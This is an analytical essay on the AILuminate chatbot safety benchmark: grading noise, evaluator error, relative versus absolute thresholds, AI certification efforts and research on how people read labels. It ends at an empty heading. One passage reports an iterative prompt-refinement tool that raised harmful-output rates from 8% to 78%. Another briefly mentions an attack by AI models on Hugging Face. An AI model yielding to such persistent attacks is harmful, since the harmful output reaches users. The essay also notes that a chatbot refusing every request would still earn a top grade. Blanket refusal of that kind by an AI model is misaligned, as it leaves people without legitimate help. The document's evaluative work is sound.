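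Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed share of violating responses, $n$ is the number of prompts, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from 0.54% to 1.83%. If the reference stays fixed at 1%, the "Good" band ends at 1.5%, so the interval extends from "Good" into "Fair".

The reference's score also comes from a sample. If the reference gave 10 violating responses too, and the two results were independent, the ratio between them could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.4, which covers "Very Good", "Good" and "Fair". The uncertainty is probably smaller, because MLCommons gives both systems the same prompts, and a prompt that draws a violating response from one may well draw one from the other.

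Noise affects AILuminate's overall grade much less. A score of 1% on all 12,000 prompts has a range of only 0.84% to 1.19%. The noise is worst in the hazard grades, which are the ones experts are supposed to use.

The uncertainty in a score matters more when the score is close to a cut-off. On hate prompts, the cut-off between "Very Good" and "Good" is 5.6%. A system that scores 5% has a range of 3.8% to 6.5%, so it could belong in either band. A system that scores 10% has a range of 8.3% to 12.0% and is clearly "Good".

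"Excellent" is a special case because its limit, 0.1%, is so low. Even a system with no violating responses to 1,000 prompts can't prove that it meets the limit. To find the highest rate still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, one solves

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05$$

which gives $p$ of about 0.3%, or three times the limit. It would take about 3,000 prompts without a single violation to bring this down to 0.1%. In the other direction, a system may give one violating response in 1,000 and still earn "Excellent" for a hazard. A system with an underlying rate of 0.2%, twice the limit, has a 41% chance of doing that well. The overall grade is again more secure: with 12,000 prompts, six or fewer violations would be enough to show that the underlying rate is below 0.1%.

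This all assumes that the evaluator judges every response correctly. Ghosh and colleagues consider evaluator error the largest source of uncertainty in AILuminate v1.0, ahead of the choice of prompts and the randomness in a system's answers. They use the evaluator's two error rates to calculate an upper and a lower bound for each score. The gap between the bounds widens as systems get worse, and they acknowledge that it can span several grades.

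When human annotators checked some of the v0.5 responses, they found that the evaluator was wrong about 46% of those it had flagged as unsafe and 13% of those it had passed. Vidgen and colleagues weighted these results by the number of flagged and passed responses, and estimated that the evaluator was right 85.6% of the time. The same weighting implies that about 15% of all responses were unsafe, three times the 4.8% that the evaluator flagged. The difference is large because the evaluator passed 95% of the responses, and 13% of that group is many missed violations. This estimate is rough because the checked responses weren't a random sample. The annotators weren't always right either, since all three agreed on only 85% of the responses.

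Ghosh and colleagues reply that the reference's score has the same bias, which substantially reduces the effect on grades. For missed violations this works well. If the evaluator overlooks a fifth of the violations in both systems, both scores fall by a fifth and the ratio stays the same. False alarms behave differently, because they add to a score instead of multiplying it. If $t$ is the true rate of violating responses and $a$ is the share of harmless responses that the evaluator wrongly flags, and it misses nothing, the measured score is

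$$t + (1-t)a$$

Suppose $a$ is 5%, and the true rates are 2% for the reference and 1% for the system. The true ratio is 0.5, which is "Very Good", but the measured scores are 6.9% and 5.95%, so the measured ratio is 0.86 and the grade is "Good". A system with a true rate of 6%, three times the reference's, should be graded "Poor". Its measured score is 10.7%, so its measured ratio is 1.55 and its grade is "Fair".

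False alarms pull every ratio towards 1, which makes good systems look worse and bad systems look better. MLCommons chose to accept false alarms when it tuned the evaluator. The reply also depends on the evaluator making mistakes at the same rate for both systems, which may not be true if one of them writes in a style the evaluator tends to flag.

Word grades do have an advantage when the difference between two scores is well within the noise, as with 9.8% and 10.1%. Readers who see those percentages in a table may mistakenly prefer the first chatbot, which they would have no reason to do if both were graded "Good". Broad bands suit imprecise measurements, as long as the score isn't near the edge of a band. If it is, MLCommons could print both candidate grades, such as "Good to Fair", which would be almost as simple to read.

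### When the reference changes

A system that gives violating responses 0.9% of the time is graded "Very Good" if the reference rate is 2%, because the ratio is 0.45. If better small models lower the reference rate to 1%, the ratio rises to 0.9 and the same system is graded only "Good", though it is as safe as before.

This is intentional. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time and so raise expectations for everyone. That is a sensible aim in an industry where an impressive result can become ordinary within two years. But a buyer who sees a product's grade drop can't tell whether the product got worse or its competitors got better, and the two call for different responses.

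At least two accessible systems are guaranteed a "Good", however badly they behave. Suppose the best two gave violating responses to 40% and 50% of the prompts. The reference would be 50%, the two ratios would be 0.8 and 1, and both systems would be "Good". No system could be "Poor", which is also true for most hazards in the Chinese draft. That grade is impossible when the reference exceeds 33.3%, and "Fair" is also impossible when it exceeds 66.7%.

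AILuminate's English reference isn't that bad overall, but it breaks the standard on about 24.4% of the indiscriminate weapons prompts. A system must therefore break the standard on roughly 73% of those prompts, three times the reference's rate, before it gets a "Poor".

The reference also differs between hazards. The table below lists the rate Vidgen and colleagues report for it on each v0.5 test, along with the resulting cut-offs for the second-best and worst grades.

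| Hazard | Reference | Moderate-Low up to | High from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate weapons | 0.3% | 0.15% | 1.2% |
| Violent crimes | 0.5% | 0.25% | 2.0% |
| Non-violent crimes | 0.7% | 0.35% | 2.8% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 0.9% | 0.45% | 3.6% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.9% | 0.45% | 3.6% |
| Hate | 1.3% | 0.65% | 5.2% |
| Sex-related crimes | 3.0% | 1.5% | 12.0% |

A system that matched the reference would be graded "Moderate" both for a score of 0.3% on weapons and for one of 3.0% on sex-related crimes, so the same grade covered a tenfold range.

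Vidgen and colleagues liked thresholds that vary by hazard, but these thresholds depend on how often small open models fail, which doesn't necessarily reflect how serious a failure is. In v0.5 the strictest limits happened to be for weapons, but child sexual exploitation, which the working group used as its example of an extremely high risk, had looser limits than non-violent crime. In v1.0 the limits for weapons went from the strictest to the most lenient, although nobody had judged weapons to be less dangerous.

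There is still a good argument for dividing by a reference. When MLCommons writes harder prompts, every system's percentage goes up, and a fixed limit would then downgrade systems that hadn't changed. If the new prompts double every system's percentage, the ratios to the reference stay the same. Printing the reference's score beside the grade would keep this benefit and remove most of the confusion. MLCommons already prints the percentage range for each grade in its detailed reports, but the summary table on its website lists only each system's name, grade and a link.

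### What the test never tried

Readers can't tell from the word "Good" that AILuminate's grades apply only to single prompts, in twelve listed categories, from users with at most a basic knowledge of safety filters.

The most important omission may be skilled attackers. Ghosh and colleagues expect that an expert who adapted their methods to a particular system would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe responses. In an exploratory study, PRISM Eval, a company that worked with MLCommons, used a tool it had built to keep improving prompts until they got harmful behaviour out of a model. In a preliminary analysis, the prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked on one system often worked less well on another, so the systems that do best against a fixed set of prompts may not be the ones that best resist a determined attacker. These figures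 don't come from the graded benchmark and may not apply to every chatbot, but they show that a system can do well against fixed prompts and still do badly against a persistent attacker.

The benchmark also leaves out ordinary use. MLCommons paid companies to write the prompts rather than use recorded conversations, partly for privacy reasons. The benchmark doesn't test long conversations, in which a vulnerable user might gradually receive worse advice, and its listed hazards don't include bias or inaccurate medical advice. Even within a listed hazard, an average annotator may overlook unacceptable responses, so MLCommons asked psychiatric specialists at Stanford to examine those about suicide and self-harm.

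A system can also get a low score for reasons other than safety. In a pilot test of systems that interpret images, commercial systems gave unsafe responses less than 1% of the time and open systems up to 14%. Some of the open systems appeared "safe by accident", because they had misunderstood the request rather than recognising and refusing it. Such a system might become more dangerous as it became more capable. AILuminate's score counts only violating responses, so a chatbot that refused every request would be useless but would still score 0% and earn an "Excellent".

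Because of these limits, Vidgen and colleagues claim only *negative predictive power* for the MLCommons benchmark. A violating response proves that a system can fail in that way, but finding none doesn't establish that the system is safe, because other prompts might still make it fail. The phrase is easy to confuse with the medical term *negative predictive value*, which means nearly the opposite. When a test's negative predictive value is high, patients can trust a negative result.

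A system can earn a relative grade of "Very Good" for child sexual exploitation even though it gave violating responses to 11% of the prompts. The grade means only that the reference gave at least twice as many violating responses. MLCommons explains on one of its results pages that a good performance means "simply that we have not identified critical safety weaknesses", but even this overstates what a relative grade shows, because testing did reveal weaknesses in that system.

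Defenders of word grades can point out that a percentage omits the scope too. "5%" doesn't show that every test was a single prompt, or that no expert attacker took part. MLCommons also lists the main limitations on the same page as the grades. But according to an appendix to the paper by Ghosh and colleagues, MLCommons had not prominently stated that the benchmark covers only a small part of the possible inputs, which the appendix lists as one of the safeguards against misleading results.

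The loss of information about scope is a weaker argument against words than the other losses are, because MLCommons would need to add a sentence explaining what the test covers whichever format it uses. Still, "Very Good" makes sense on its own, while someone who reads "5%" has to ask what it is 5% of, and the answer begins to describe the test.

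## The case for absolute thresholds and certification

People who favour absolute thresholds agree that a bare percentage is hard to use and that the current words mislead. But they object that a parent or a purchasing officer wants to know whether a chatbot is safe enough for a particular use, and can't learn that from a relative grade that compares it with small open models. They argue that whoever issues the grade should set a threshold for a stated use, test the product against it, sign the result and say when it expires.

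Certification in other industries works roughly like this. CEN's *European Standards and conformity assessment*, from one of Europe's official standards bodies, divides the work into five steps. Assessors plan the test and choose samples, gather evidence, review whether the evidence is good enough, decide whether the product conforms, and issue a statement. AILuminate has much of what the early steps require. But MLCommons mostly compares the product with the reference system instead of deciding whether it conforms.

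CEN adds that a requirement can be as exact as "at least 300 h watertight" or as general as "safe". A certificate for a general requirement is still absolute, because it doesn't depend on other products, but the assessor has to decide what "safe" means. The case for certification is much stronger if someone can define "safe" numerically.

### How examiners choose a pass mark

Licensing exams pose a similar problem. A nursing exam should separate people who can practise safely from those who can't, but the questions alone don't show whether the pass mark should be 55% or 75%. Passing the top half of candidates would avoid having to choose a mark, but it would license unsafe nurses in a weak year.

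Many examining boards use a method that the American psychometrician William Angoff described in 1971. The board recruits judges who know the profession and asks them to imagine a *borderline candidate*, someone only just competent enough to pass. For each question, every judge estimates the probability that this candidate would answer correctly. A judge's estimates add up to the score that the judge expects from a borderline candidate, and the average across judges becomes the pass mark:

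$$C = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{i=1}^{I} p_{ij}$$

Here $J$ is the number of judges, $I$ is the number of questions, and $p_{ij}$ is judge $j$'s estimate for question $i$. The table shows a made-up exam with four questions and three judges.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
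| Expected score | 2.6 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

The average is 2.6 out of 4, or 65%. Every candidate could reach that mark, or none could.

The method still depends on judgement. Judge B alone would have set the pass mark at 55% and Judge C at 75%. Judges often find the probabilities hard to estimate, so boards commonly let them discuss their answers and try again. Some boards also show them how real candidates performed, which brings back a little of the comparison that the method was meant to avoid. But the board gains a record of the estimates, so anyone who thinks the pass mark is too low can look up which ones produced it and argue about those.

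A panel could do the same with AILuminate's prompts by estimating how often a barely acceptable chatbot would give a violating response to each one. However, the judges would first have to work out what "acceptable" means, because nobody has much experience with barely acceptable chatbots comparable to that of experienced nurses, who have worked with weak colleagues and seen what went wrong.

The panel would also have to change how the scores combine, by setting a separate threshold for each hazard and requiring a product to meet all of them. If scores combined as they do in an exam, where right answers can make up for wrong ones, a chatbot that was careless about suicide could pass because it was careful about defamation.

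### From violating responses to harm

Vidgen and colleagues take their definitions from an international standard. A *hazard* is a source or situation with a potential for harm, and *harm* is an event or development that damages people or causes them loss. A violating response is closer to a hazard than to a harm, because somebody may read it and do nothing, or may already have known what it contained.

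To set a threshold in terms of harm, an assessor would need to know how often people send hazardous prompts, how often a violating response leads to harm, how severe that harm is, and how much of it is tolerable. For harm of a given severity, the expected number of cases is

$$D = n \times v \times q$$

where $n$ is the number of hazardous prompts in a period, $v$ is the share that draw a violating response, and $q$ is the probability that a violating response leads to a case of harm. If $D_{max}$ is the largest tolerable number of cases, the threshold is

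$$v_{max} = \frac{D_{max}}{n \times q}$$

Severity matters because $D_{max}$ should be much lower for deaths than for, say, small financial losses.

Suppose people send a chatbot 100,000 prompts about self-harm a year, one violating response in 1,000 leads to a serious injury, and the assessor tolerates one such injury a year. The threshold for violating responses is then 1% of all responses to these prompts. If one violating response in 100 leads to an injury, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and if only one in 10,000 does, it rises to 10%. Someone also has to defend tolerating one injury rather than none, which is a moral and political question that can't be settled with a benchmark.

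The number of hazardous prompts matters just as much. The three made-up services in the table all have a violation rate of 1%. The last column shows the threshold each would need to produce no more than 100 violating responses a month.

| Service | Hazardous prompts a month | Violating responses at 1% | Threshold for 100 violating responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework helper at a few schools | 1,000 | 10 | 10% |
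| Assistant for a national retailer | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Global consumer chatbot | 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.001% |

All three services would have the same safety score, though one would give 10,000 times as many violating responses as another. Under these assumptions, AILuminate's absolute threshold of 0.1% would suit the retailer but be a hundred times too strict for the homework helper and a hundred times too lenient for the global chatbot.

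A stricter standard for a more popular product can seem odd, because a child faces the same risk per prompt from the global chatbot as from the homework helper. A parent might reasonably want a threshold based on one child's use. If a child sends two hazardous prompts a month to a chatbot with a 1% violation rate, and the responses are independent, the child has about a 21% chance of getting at least one violating response within a year. A health ministry would care more about the total number of violating responses across the country. So even a well-founded threshold can't serve everyone unless it comes with a statement of whose risk it limits.

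These calculations also assume that a chatbot fails as often in use as it does in the test. AILuminate's prompts came from paid suppliers, and people who send hazardous prompts to a real service may write differently or keep trying until something works. To check this assumption, the assessor would need data from the service, which the developer usually holds.

Very low thresholds are hard to test. Showing with 95% confidence that a system's violation rate is below 0.001% would take about 300,000 prompts with no violating responses, 25 times as many prompts as AILuminate uses. Even then, a fixed set of prompts can reveal problems but can't prove there are none, so an assessor would need other evidence, such as attacks by experts and incident records.

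Insurers have a financial reason to want these missing quantities. Dawson (2026), in *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems*, explains that insurers price a risk by estimating how a system could fail, how likely each failure is and how much it would cost. He writes that probability and severity "cannot be read off a benchmark score" and have to come from evidence of how the system behaves in use. Dawson's company, Armilla AI, sells AI insurance and would benefit from a market for certificates. But an insurer also loses money when it trusts a bad certificate, so it has a reason to care whether the certificate is right.

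### Setting a threshold without enough evidence

The v0.5 working group considered fixed thresholds and itself raised the main objection to them, which was that there was too little evidence to set them and they would have to differ by hazard.

The second part is less of a problem than it seems, because thresholds should differ by hazard if the harms differ, and the formula above would set them that way.

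The lack of evidence makes it difficult to set a threshold. In the self-harm example, raising $q$ from one in 10,000 to one in 100 lowered the threshold from 10% to 0.1%, and nobody currently knows $q$ well enough to rule out either figure. An assessor who picked a threshold in between would be guessing.

Supporters can reply that a guess is acceptable if the assessor labels it as one and revises it openly. An assessor could publish a provisional threshold with the assumed number of prompts, the assumed probability of harm and a review date. If a hospital study later showed that violating responses led to injury ten times as often as assumed, the threshold would fall to a tenth of its old value, and anyone could trace the change to the revised assumption. MLCommons has in a sense begun to do this with its 0.1% cut-off for "Excellent". Vidgen and colleagues described their grading system as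 open and adjustable for different uses.

This reply is more convincing for specialists, who would read the assumptions, than for a parent who sees only that a product passed. A relative grade can be accurate even if readers misunderstand it, but an absolute grade based on a bad guess misleads everyone who relies on it, including those who know what it means. Thresholds would also be awkward to revise, because a stricter one would take certificates away from products that hadn't changed, and their makers would probably fight it.

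An expiry date makes this easier, because a maker knows from the start that the product must meet whatever threshold applies at renewal. It also suits a technology that changes quickly. Vidgen and colleagues planned frequent updates to their benchmark because new models, new uses and new user habits would otherwise make it less relevant, and the same changes would make a certificate outdated.

### The AILuminate risk label

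In February 2026, MLCommons announced the AILuminate Global Assurance Program, with backing from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. MLCommons plans a testing service for developers, with practice and official runs, and a framework for adapting the benchmark to other languages, regions and industries. It also plans an AILuminate Risk Label for "decision-makers and non-specialists", which would condense benchmark results for companies to use when buying AI. Vidgen and colleagues designed v0.5 of the benchmark for a narrower audience of developers, companies that build on other companies' models, and regulators and standards makers.

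MLCommons justifies the program in terms of absolute risk thresholds. Standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI, don't specify how to show that a model performs "within acceptable risk thresholds", and MLCommons wants to fill that gap. But it calls the label a "consistent, comparable indicator of model safety", which sounds more like a relative grade. The announcement gives no cut-offs, so the label could turn out to be absolute or relative.

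It also does not include an expiry date or specify who would be liable if a labelled product caused harm. MLCommons would run the program, and two of the backers, Google and Microsoft, make models that MLCommons has graded. MLCommons already invites organisations to refer to its risk labels when vetting suppliers, although the same announcement describes the label as an aim.

### The Appia Foundation

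The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, launched the Appia Foundation on 17 June. Its thirteen initial members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Siemens and Mastercard, along with the testing company Nemko and Dawson's employer, Armilla. They plan to write public specifications that turn standards and regulations into criteria an assessor can check. One layer of the specifications will cover what is required, and another will cover how to evaluate it.

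The results will be absolute in form, because a system either meets the specified criteria or doesn't. Members are still drafting the criteria, which may cover documents and procedures more than violation rates. The Appia Foundation calls conformity "a technical result, not a legal status" and claims no regulatory authority. It hasn't decided whether to own any assessment schemes, so it isn't clear who would sign a certificate.

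Appia also wants companies to pass evidence down the supply chain. Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles*, an article on a French technology site, gives the example of a recruitment tool. One company makes the language model, a second adapts it to assess candidates, a contractor connects it to the employer's systems, and the employer's staff configure it. Under Appia's plan, the second company could rely on the first company's evidence instead of repeating the tests, and each would remain accountable for its own part.

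Reusing a model's grade when another company builds a product on it would save a lot of work, but it fits safety scores poorly. MLCommons treats a model with a new system prompt or filter as a different system, so the original grade doesn't apply to it. Even if the violation rate stayed the same, the new product could receive 10,000 times as many hazardous prompts, so a rate that was acceptable for the first company might not be for the second.

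Clubic also points out that the founders are writing rules they will have to follow. Appia replies that its working groups are open to all members, its specifications will be public, and an advisory board will include academics, governments and civil society. Advisers can object to a lenient threshold, but the members write the specifications.

### California's two laws

California enacted two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate the people who assess AI. One of them, SB 813, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating auditors as *independent verification organizations*. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. They may charge the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. The law contains no safety threshold, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial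 Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary.

An earlier version of the bill came much closer to certification. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from models that no longer met their requirements. In injury lawsuits, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the evidence showed otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek a certificate, but also a reason to look for a lenient certifier. A later version, which a California State Assembly committee analysed, would have had a state commission write minimum standards and more demanding safety standards.

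Legislators dropped all of this. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that follows a standard identified under the final law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the developer can still be found liable. The agency must also state publicly that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

The second law, AB 1405, covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct these audits. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor's report must include the scope of the audit, its results, its limitations and any important gaps in the evidence. The auditor must also sign and date a statement that the audit followed the law's requirements, but this doesn't certify that the system is safe. The report goes to the company, and the law doesn't require the company to show it to buyers.

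These results are absolute because the auditor checks a company's controls against requirements, not against its competitors' controls. A company could still have all the required controls and a chatbot with a high violation rate. The auditor is accountable for the quality of the audit. It must keep its records for ten years and may not audit its own work. The state can remove it from the register or refer it to the attorney general.

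Independence can be difficult to achieve, partly because testing is expensive. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI supplied the credits free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. METR also relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. An assessor that depends on a developer for access and money is in a weaker position to fail that developer's products, though this doesn't show that METR's findings were biased.

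Neither law forces a developer to get an audit. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, argues in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) that a voluntary scheme could help buyers and encourage companies to compete on trustworthiness, provided it is rigorous and independent. It calls compulsory certification of every AI system impractical. Several organisations, including OpenAI, had told NTIA they supported licences for the most capable models, while others feared licensing would protect large companies from new competitors. A voluntary scheme avoids that danger, but developers that expect to fail can choose not to apply, and buyers can't tell them apart from developers that never got round to applying.

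### Whether a relative benchmark can support a safety label

Of these projects, the AILuminate label is aimed most directly at people who won't read the methodology, and it may be based on mostly relative grades. A chatbot that gives violating responses to 5% of hate prompts is graded "Very Good" on that hazard in the English test. At that rate, it would give about 10 violating responses a month at a school whose users send it 200 such prompts, and about 100,000 on a social network whose users send it 2 million. Both would see the same label, and neither could tell from it whether the risk was acceptable.

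The scores behind the grades could still be useful. An assessor could combine the 5% figure with the expected number of prompts and the likely harm, then compare the result with a threshold. AILuminate could therefore supply one part of a certificate, but a label that showed only the relative grade would omit the figure the assessor needs.

Buyers may also turn a relative grade into a requirement. Suppose a school district's contract requires a current grade of "Good" or better, and a supplier's chatbot qualifies because it gives violating responses at 1.4 times the reference's rate. If a new edition of the benchmark uses a reference that gives violating responses half as often, the ratio rises to 2.8 and the grade drops to "Fair". The supplier is then in breach of contract, even though its chatbot is as safe as before. A less safe reference would let worse chatbots qualify.

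MLCommons could prevent this by freezing the reference score used for the label. That would make the grade absolute, but someone would still have to explain why the failure rate of a small open model from 2024 is the right threshold.

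## Do non-specialists take a grade for a certificate?

MLCommons, the critics of word grades and the supporters of certification all accept that "Very Good" isn't a certificate. They disagree about whether a parent or a purchasing officer knows that. The words do little harm if most readers understand that AILuminate's grades compare chatbots with other systems, but they mislead the people MLCommons wrote them for if most readers think somebody has judged the chatbot safe.

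No one appears to have published an experiment that showed AI benchmark grades to non-specialists and asked them what the grades meant. The nearest experiments used seals, certificates and traffic lights for AI products, many of them invented, and mostly measured trust. They offer some hints, but they don't measure what share of readers misunderstand a grade, which is the figure needed to support the argument.

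### Three ways to misread a grade

A reader can mistake a relative grade for an absolute one. A parent who sees "Very Good" for child sexual exploitation may conclude that the chatbot almost never gives a violating response on that subject, even though the rate could be as high as 11%.

A reader can also mistake a narrow test for a judgement of the whole product. AILuminate does not check whether a chatbot's homework help is accurate, how it behaves in long conversations or what it does with pupils' data, but a school that sees "Good" may assume that the testers checked all three. The school could make this mistake even if it understood that the grade is a comparison.

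A reader can also mistake a test result for an official guarantee. A buyer may believe that a regulator has approved the chatbot, or that somebody will pay if it causes harm. MLCommons has no power to approve products and declines to guarantee that they are safe.

These mistakes need different remedies. Printing the name of the reference system next to the grade might help the parent, but not a buyer who thinks a government agency issued the grade. With a fixed threshold, the grade would mean that the chatbot is "safe enough" on the tested hazards, but the school could still assume the testers had checked the homework help.

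### More trust isn't proof of misreading

Most of the research is on whether people trust an AI system more when it has a label. An increase in trust alone doesn't show that people were misled, because someone who understands a relative grade should also trust a highly graded chatbot more than an ungraded one.

Suppose a parent thinks that half of all chatbots are acceptable for her child. Suppose also that 60% of the acceptable ones earn a "Very Good", and so do 30% of the unacceptable ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a chatbot with this grade is acceptable:

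$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 0.67$$

Her confidence should rise from 50% to 67%. If it rises to 95%, she has read too much into the grade. A researcher who only asks whether she trusts the chatbot more can't tell these cases apart, because she would say yes in both.

This limits what one can learn from the AI experiment closest to a test of grades. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 adults in Germany and Austria pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a red, yellow or green light. She told participants that the colour showed how well the product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI, and she briefly described each criterion. She didn't tell them where the cut-offs were or how the criteria combined into one colour. There were no cut-offs,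 because she paired colours and products at random.

Participants trusted green products most and red ones least. They were more willing to accept and use products with a better colour, and to pay more for them. So people will act on a grade without knowing how anyone calculated it. But Pfeuffer didn't ask participants whether they took green to mean "safe enough" or "better than most", and there was no correct answer because the products were invented.

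People trusted products without a label about as much as products with a yellow light. Their average trust was around 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below the midpoint. This seems a sensible response to a middling grade. But AILuminate's middle grade is "Good", and people may not respond to a word of praise as they do to a yellow light.

In an earlier experiment, Pfeuffer (2025, *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*) gave 102 people graphical and text labels showing three levels of data security and privacy. People trusted products more, and felt less anxious about them, when the label used text than when a graphical label gave the same information. But they were willing to pay more for products with graphical labels. The results suggest that words can raise trust even when the information is no better, although the labels covered data protection, not harmful responses.

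None of this shows how many people mistake a relative grade for an absolute one. Peters and colleagues' experiments on hospital labels don't show this either.

### What people think a label covers

There is better evidence on whether people overestimate a label's scope. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) studied the Digital Trust Label, a real certificate that a Swiss foundation developed for digital services. Outside auditors check a service against 35 criteria, a committee reviews their report, and the provider must fix any failures before it gets the label. The label lasts three years, with two audits during that time.

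The researchers interviewed twelve people who had heard of AI but didn't work with it, including a waitress, a dancer, a bike messenger and a retired teacher. They asked whether the label's four headings covered what the interviewees had expected.

| Heading | An example of what it requires | Interviewees whose expectations it matched |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Encrypting data in transit so that outsiders can't read it | 11 of 12 |
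| Data protection | Taking responsibility for managing data properly | 9 of 12 |
| Reliability | Doing what is needed to keep the service running | 8 of 12 |
| Fair user interaction | Treating users equally, without price discrimination based on their data | 2 of 12 |

This is the closest thing in the AI research to a count of people who misread a label, and the result depends heavily on the heading. Almost everyone read "security" correctly, but almost nobody did so for "fair user interaction". "Reliability" can mislead in a different way. In the example, a provider can satisfy it by keeping the service available, but a patient who hears that a diagnostic AI is "reliable" may well think that its diagnoses are usually right.

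AILuminate's hazard grades could cause the same confusion. For instance, a good grade for medical advice reflects disclaimers, not accuracy. Still, twelve interviews can't show what share of the public would misunderstand a heading, and five of the interviewees were students.

Scharowski and colleagues then surveyed 302 people who matched the Swiss population by age and gender. Each participant chose one low-stakes use of AI, such as music recommendations, and one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis or hiring. They rated their trust in each use from 0 to 100, learned about the label, and rated both again assuming the AI had it. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones.

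In answer to another question, about 71% said they would be more likely to accept an AI's decision or recommendation if it had the label, and 14% said they wouldn't. But the label doesn't measure how often the AI is right. Someone who accepts a diagnosis more readily because of it is relying mostly on evidence about data handling and service standards. A company that passes an audit may be more careful in other ways too, so the label gives some reason for trust, but it is weak evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

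Other answers suggest that people do notice missing information. Only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI, while 21% disagreed and the rest couldn't say. One interviewee wanted to know whether an AI had been right 99% of the time or only 80%. Some warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Non-specialists can notice such omissions in an interview that lasts an hour or more, but a parent choosing a chatbot will probably spend less time on the question.

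The survey may also exaggerate the increase in trust, because the same people gave ratings before and after they learned about the label and could guess what the researchers were looking for. The foundation behind the label contributed 2,500 Swiss francs towards the survey sample, although the researchers report that they designed and analysed the study independently.

Pfeuffer's 2026 experiment also tested whether people extend a product's grade to its brand. After participants had rated the products, she showed them the brands' logos again and asked for their opinion of each brand. A red light on a fridge didn't lower people's opinion of the brand that made it, and the evidence against an effect was fairly strong. This suggests that people don't stretch a grade as far as they can. However, each logo had appeared with only one product, and Pfeuffer points out that a single pairing is rarely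 enough to change people's feelings about a brand.

People may also draw conclusions about products that have no label. In three experiments by de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Black Boxes*), certification labels raised trust in AI systems and the intention to use them. Participants who had seen a labelled system also trusted unlabelled systems less. But when labels are voluntary, a missing label is weak evidence against a system, as Scharowski and colleagues point out, because the system may never have been audited. Similarly, MLCommons may never have tested a chatbot that is missing from its list of results.

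### Whether people assume official approval

Some people may think that AI products have official approval even before they see a grade. Pfeuffer, drawing on a 2023 international survey, writes that people often wrongly assume that safeguards like the European Commission's are already in place, for example for AI in healthcare. People similarly overestimate what official approval of a drug means. A grade could strengthen an existing belief in official approval, so an experiment on grades needs a control group that sees no grade.

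Pfeuffer's case for labels with several levels shows how easily a grade can suggest approval. She argues that the existence of such a label "conveys that the product has been certified" and that the level adds detail. That would be true of the compulsory labels she recommends, on which even the lowest level could stand for a legal minimum, but not of AILuminate, because a chatbot graded "Poor" hasn't met any minimum. Shoppers used to compulsory labels on fridges and light bulbs might not realise this.

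*How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) found that the choice of certifying organisation affected perceived trustworthiness more than any other feature of a certificate. The criteria and frequency of certification mattered moderately, and a company's certification of itself hardly mattered. This should reassure anyone who worries that people treat every badge as a guarantee.

Kahdan and colleagues also found that, for high-risk uses, people had more confidence in a certificate for the AI application itself than in one for the way a company develops or manages AI. So at least some readers notice what a certificate covers when the label states it, but AILuminate's one-word grades don't state what they cover.

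Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found even less sign of unquestioning trust. In their preregistered online study, seals generally didn't change people's trust in AI systems. Trust rose only among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants understood verification seals least of all the types, but wanted verification most. This is worrying because an organisation that offered something resembling verification would find willing customers who couldn't easily tell what they were getting.

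How these findings apply to AILuminate depends on what people think of MLCommons, the consortium behind it. Most parents have probably never heard of MLCommons, so they may ignore its grades, or they may guess what kind of organisation it is. When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award an AI label, 49% of the answers named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company. One interviewee hoped for an organisation without "any vested interest". These answers show who people want to issue labels, not who they think issues them. But a parent who assumes that MLCommons is an independent watchdog would be surprised to learn that its members include companies whose products it grades.

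The labels in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) looked like the energy labels on household appliances. The interviews point to similar worries about issuers, with one interviewee wanting a central scheme so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label". Some interviewees worried that the technical measurements would overwhelm or bore ordinary users. The Lamarr Institute's *AI Labels* shows one of the prototypes, which rates a small image-recognition model on one named task and lists the hardware and software. It would be hard to mistake this label for a verdict on the whole product, but few parents could use it.

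### People who ignore labels

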